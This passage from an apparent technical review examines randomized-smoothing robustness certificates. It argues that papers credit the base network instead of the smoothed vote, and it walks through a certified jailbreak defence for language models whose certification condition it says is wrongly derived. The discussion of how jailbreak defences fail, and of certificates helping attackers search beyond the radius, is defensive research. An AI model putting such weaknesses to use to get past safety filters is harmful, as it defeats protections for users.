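The radius counts changes to the shortened text. If an attacker changes one word of the original, the language model may keep different words, so one edit can become several. The corollary also limits only how far an edit can move a class's share of all the copies, while the program counts only the copies in the largest group after the filter in step 3. If A wins 55% of all copies and the filter discards a fifth of them, none of which voted for A, then A's share of the counted copies is 69%, which the corollary doesn't cover.

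Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a language model to give harmful help it should refuse. Their abstract correctly attributes the guarantee to "the statistical stability of an ensemble" instead of a single pass, but ends by promising that "a model remains robust". They also call the certificate "deterministic", although their program samples votes and typically allows an error rate of 0.001.

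In this case the wording is the smaller problem. The program hides all but k of the N tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's text, has a fine-tuned model label what remains as safe or harmful, and repeats this with other random selections. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the selections that contain none of them make up a share

P₀ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The attacker can change the votes of all the other selections, so the leading class is safe only if its lead exceeds 2(1 − P₀). This is the same arithmetic as for image patches. In their derivation and their algorithm, Cheng and colleagues require only a lead above 1 − 2P₀, which is lower by 100 percentage points.

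Suppose the text has 100 tokens, the program keeps 50, and the vote is 99% to 1%. Under the paper's condition, the certified radius is six tokens. But replacing six tokens would affect 98.7% of the selections, so the attacker could change almost the entire vote. Under the correct condition, the radius is zero. The paper's other main result, that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, comes from running attacks and doesn't depend on this condition.

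Zhenpeng Li's *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* is much more exact. The main theorem states its guarantee for the smoothed classifier and limits it to the features that an attacker controls directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes. Li lists the certified accuracy of an unsmoothed model as "zero by definition". The paper also distinguishes L∞ attack budgets from L2 budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change each of 14 features by up to 0.05, which can add up to an L2 distance of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187. On one dataset, the smoothed LLaMA3-8B detector had a certified accuracy of 76% at an L2 radius of 0.05 and 69% at 0.187, and only the second figure covers the L∞ budget.

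Li makes two small errors. The results tables label each row with only the language model's name, and the attacker section states the goal as g(x + δ) = f(x). The theorem gives g(x + δ) = g(x), which is equivalent only if f(x) = g(x).

Hedayatnia and colleagues write that smoothing offers certification for "the smoothed version of any classifier", and the words "the smoothed version of" make the claim correct.

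The table compares the wording in different parts of each paper.

| Paper | Title or abstract | Tables or figures | Formal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A "new classifier" | Smoothed classifier | Smoothed classifier |
| Salman and colleagues (2020) | Any pretrained classifier | ResNet-50 | Vote over denoiser and classifier |
| Seferis and colleagues | Vision-language models | LLaVA 1.6 | Vote over judged replies |
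| Wang and colleagues | "LLM robustness" | Radius from the vote | Smoothed classifier |
| Cheng and colleagues | An ensemble, then "a model" | Smoothed classifier | Smoothed classifier |
| *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* | A defence for any classifier | LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B | Smoothed classifier, attacker-controlled features only |

The last column lists the right kind of object in every row. The loosest wording is in the abstracts and captions, which more people read.

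### Pretrained classifiers behind a denoiser

Crediting the certificate to the trained network is most misleading when the classifier was trained before anyone planned to smooth it. Denoised smoothing, introduced by Salman and colleagues in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of such a classifier instead of retraining it on noisy images. The denoiser and classifier together serve as the base network f.

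Salman and colleagues state that they make the combination of denoiser and classifier robust, "not the old pretrained classifier". This description still omits the vote, and a single pass through the denoiser and classifier has no certificate either. They note that earlier defences that cleaned an image before classifying it soon failed against stronger attacks.

They trained the denoiser in two ways. The simpler one makes its output resemble the original image. The other, called the stability objective, trains it so that the classifier gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. This makes the vote more likely to match the classifier's prediction on the clean image, which Jeong and Shin's consistency training doesn't use. But the stability objective doesn't change how the classifier itself responds to a slightly altered image.

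At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser certified 4% of images. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% if the defender could only query the classifier. Smoothing a ResNet-50 trained with noise certified 52%. Salman and colleagues describe the improvement from the denoiser as a boost to the certified accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50. But that network's weights did not change, so every adversarial example that fooled it on its own still does.

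Salman and colleagues also applied denoised smoothing to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they sent the service 100 denoised noisy copies at σ = 0.25 and took a vote over the top labels. If α is 0.001, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.375. The abstract describes the method as provably defending the services, but the services didn't change. A customer who sends Google one photograph still gets one answer from the original model, and the paper cites earlier attacks that fooled that model.

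*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover images multiplied by √a and mixed with noise of variance 1 − a, for many values of a between 0 and 1. Smoothing adds noise of variance σ² without shrinking the image, so the program has to convert the noisy image to the form the diffusion model was trained on.

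1. It finds the value of a for which (1 − a)/a = σ².
2. It adds noise to the photograph and multiplies the result by √a.
3. It runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. It runs the classifier on the estimate, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the vote.

One ImageNet system combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a BEiT classifier with 305 million. Voting over 10,000 noisy copies of each image, it certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. At radius 1.0 it certified 54.3%, and at 2.0 it certified 29.5%.

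The pretrained classifier deserves only part of the credit. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the same classifier labelled between 13.5% and 72.3% of denoised images correctly, depending on the noise levels used to train the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues suggest that at high noise the diffusion model can generate features of another class, which the classifier then recognises. The vote is also less accurate than the classifier alone on clean images. On ImageNet, BEiT alone labels 88.6% correctly and the vote at σ = 0.25 labels 82.8% correctly, so BEiT is right and the vote is wrong or abstains on roughly 6% of images or more.

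In "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!", Carlini and colleagues correctly define the base classifier as the denoiser followed by the standard classifier. But their headline claim, that they "certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet", doesn't specify which classifier is certified, so readers may credit the pretrained one. The method is "free" in that it needs no extra training, but certification still takes time. Their CIFAR-10 pipeline processed 825 noisy images a second on one data-centre GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

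What the owner of a pretrained classifier may claim depends on what runs when a user sends an image.

| What runs for each image | What the owner may claim |
|---|---|
| Classifier, once | Accuracy on clean images and under tested attacks, but no certified radius |
| Denoiser and classifier, once | The same two kinds of result, measured for this combination, but no certified radius |
| Vote over noise, denoiser and classifier | A certified radius for each image the program has certified |

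If a customer builds the vote around a provider's service, the certificate covers the customer's system, though the provider may say that its model works well as a base classifier. The certificate applies only to the version of the model that answered the queries, and the provider may update the model without notice.

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, show how a provider can offer a guarantee about its own network. They separate "base classifier" certification, which covers a classifier run directly, from "smoothed classifier" certification, which covers a vote. The provider runs an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and each client trains a small classifier on those features. Smoothing the encoder and classifier together takes about 10,000 queries to the provider for each test image, while their method takes two.

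1. The client sends the image and receives its features.
2. The client certifies its small classifier, finding how far the features can move before the answer might change.
3. The client sends this distance back, and the provider returns an image radius within which the features provably move less than that.

If the client certifies its classifier directly in step 2, the certificate covers one pass through the encoder and one through the classifier. If the client smooths the classifier, the certificate covers a vote in which only the features receive noise, and the encoder still runs once. Either way, the provider guarantees a limit on its encoder. Qu and colleagues also trained the encoder to keep that limit small. In one test with smoothed classifiers, this training raised the average certified radius from 0.011 to 0.275.

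### How users may read a certificate

A certificate can mislead readers even when it is attributed to the right classifier. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, their International Conference on Machine Learning paper, that researchers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that the input is clean and the answer is right, which a deployed system can't verify.

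Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until g returns "speed limit", and f gives that answer on 90% of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, the altered photograph has a certified radius of 0.64 for the wrong class. If g classified the original correctly, the original must be at least 0.64 away, so the certificate rules out an attack only if the user knows the attacker could not have moved the image that far.

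Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who can see the radius knows that no other class lies within it and can search farther out. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They warn that certification could become "security theater" if customers who hear the word "guarantee" stop using other protections.

They respond to two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but say that the benefit may not outweigh the complacency that a promise of guaranteed robustness encourages. The second is that researchers currently write for technical readers and can leave public communication until later. They reply that technical readers also need to know a certificate's limits, and that non-specialists may misread or overestimate a certificate if nobody explains those limits.

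The mathematical points are solid, but the prediction about complacency is not backed by user data. Cullen and colleagues call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. They discuss certified classifiers in general, but crediting the base network f with the certificate adds to the risk they describe, because a customer might then run f itself, which has no certificate.

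### When the shorthand does no harm

There are good reasons to call the smoothed classifier "the model." If a product always runs the noise, the network and the vote together, and users cannot call the network alone, then the whole pipeline is the model. Specialists know the convention, and repeating "the smoothed classifier built on LLaMA3-8B" makes a paper harder to read.

The shorthand also works for comparisons. If two networks are tested with the same noise, sample size and error rate, any difference in certified accuracy comes from the networks, apart from sampling error. A table that lists certified accuracy as 76% for LLaMA3-8B and 68% for Qwen3-8B is a reasonable way to show which is the better base for smoothing.

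These claims cause trouble when someone runs the network without the vote, for example to save compute. Li's detector needs 200 passes to certify each input, which Li says rules out real-time use. Network monitoring often has to happen in real time, so an operator would be tempted to use fewer passes or only one. The mistake is worse with a denoiser pipeline, because its pretrained classifier gains no resistance to attack from being in the pipeline. A noise-trained network may keep some resistance when it runs alone.

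A paper can use "the model" as shorthand if it defines the term once, next to its headline number, and says that the certificate doesn't apply to a single pass through the base network.

### What an exact claim names

A reader needs seven facts to know what a smoothing certificate covers.

- The base network and its version, with everything else that processes each noisy copy, such as a denoiser or a judge.
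- The noise, meaning its distribution, its level and the parts of the input that receive it. Li's certificate covers only the features that receive noise.
- The vote or sampling rule, including the number of copies for certifying, the number for answering users, and when the program abstains.
- The error probability for each certificate. Only an exact count justifies the word "deterministic".
- The norm. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 photograph covers a change to every pixel value only if each changes by less than about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step out of 255.
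- The radius, because a certified accuracy means nothing without one.
- The inputs tested. A score of 71.1% on 1,000 random images has a margin of about 3 percentage points for ImageNet as a whole, and a new photograph has no certificate until the program certifies it.

With these facts, the claim that Carlini and colleagues "certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet" becomes:

A classifier adds Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) to 10,000 copies of a photograph, passes each copy once through a diffusion denoiser and then through BEiT, and takes a vote over the results. For 71.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, it gave the right answer with a certificate that no change smaller than 0.5 in L2 distance alters that answer. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most α (usually 0.001) and applies to the voting classifier, not to BEiT run alone.

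Seferis and colleagues' caption about the certified accuracy of LLaVA 1.6 becomes:

For each harmful prompt in the test set, LLaVA 1.6 replies to up to 10,000 copies of the accompanying image, each with Gaussian noise added at σ = 0.5, and Gemma 2 (9B) judges each reply harmful or harmless. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of prompts for which the majority verdict is "harmless" and is certified to stay so if the image changes by less than r in L2 distance. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001. It doesn't cover individual replies from LLaVA 1.6 or changes to the text of the prompt.
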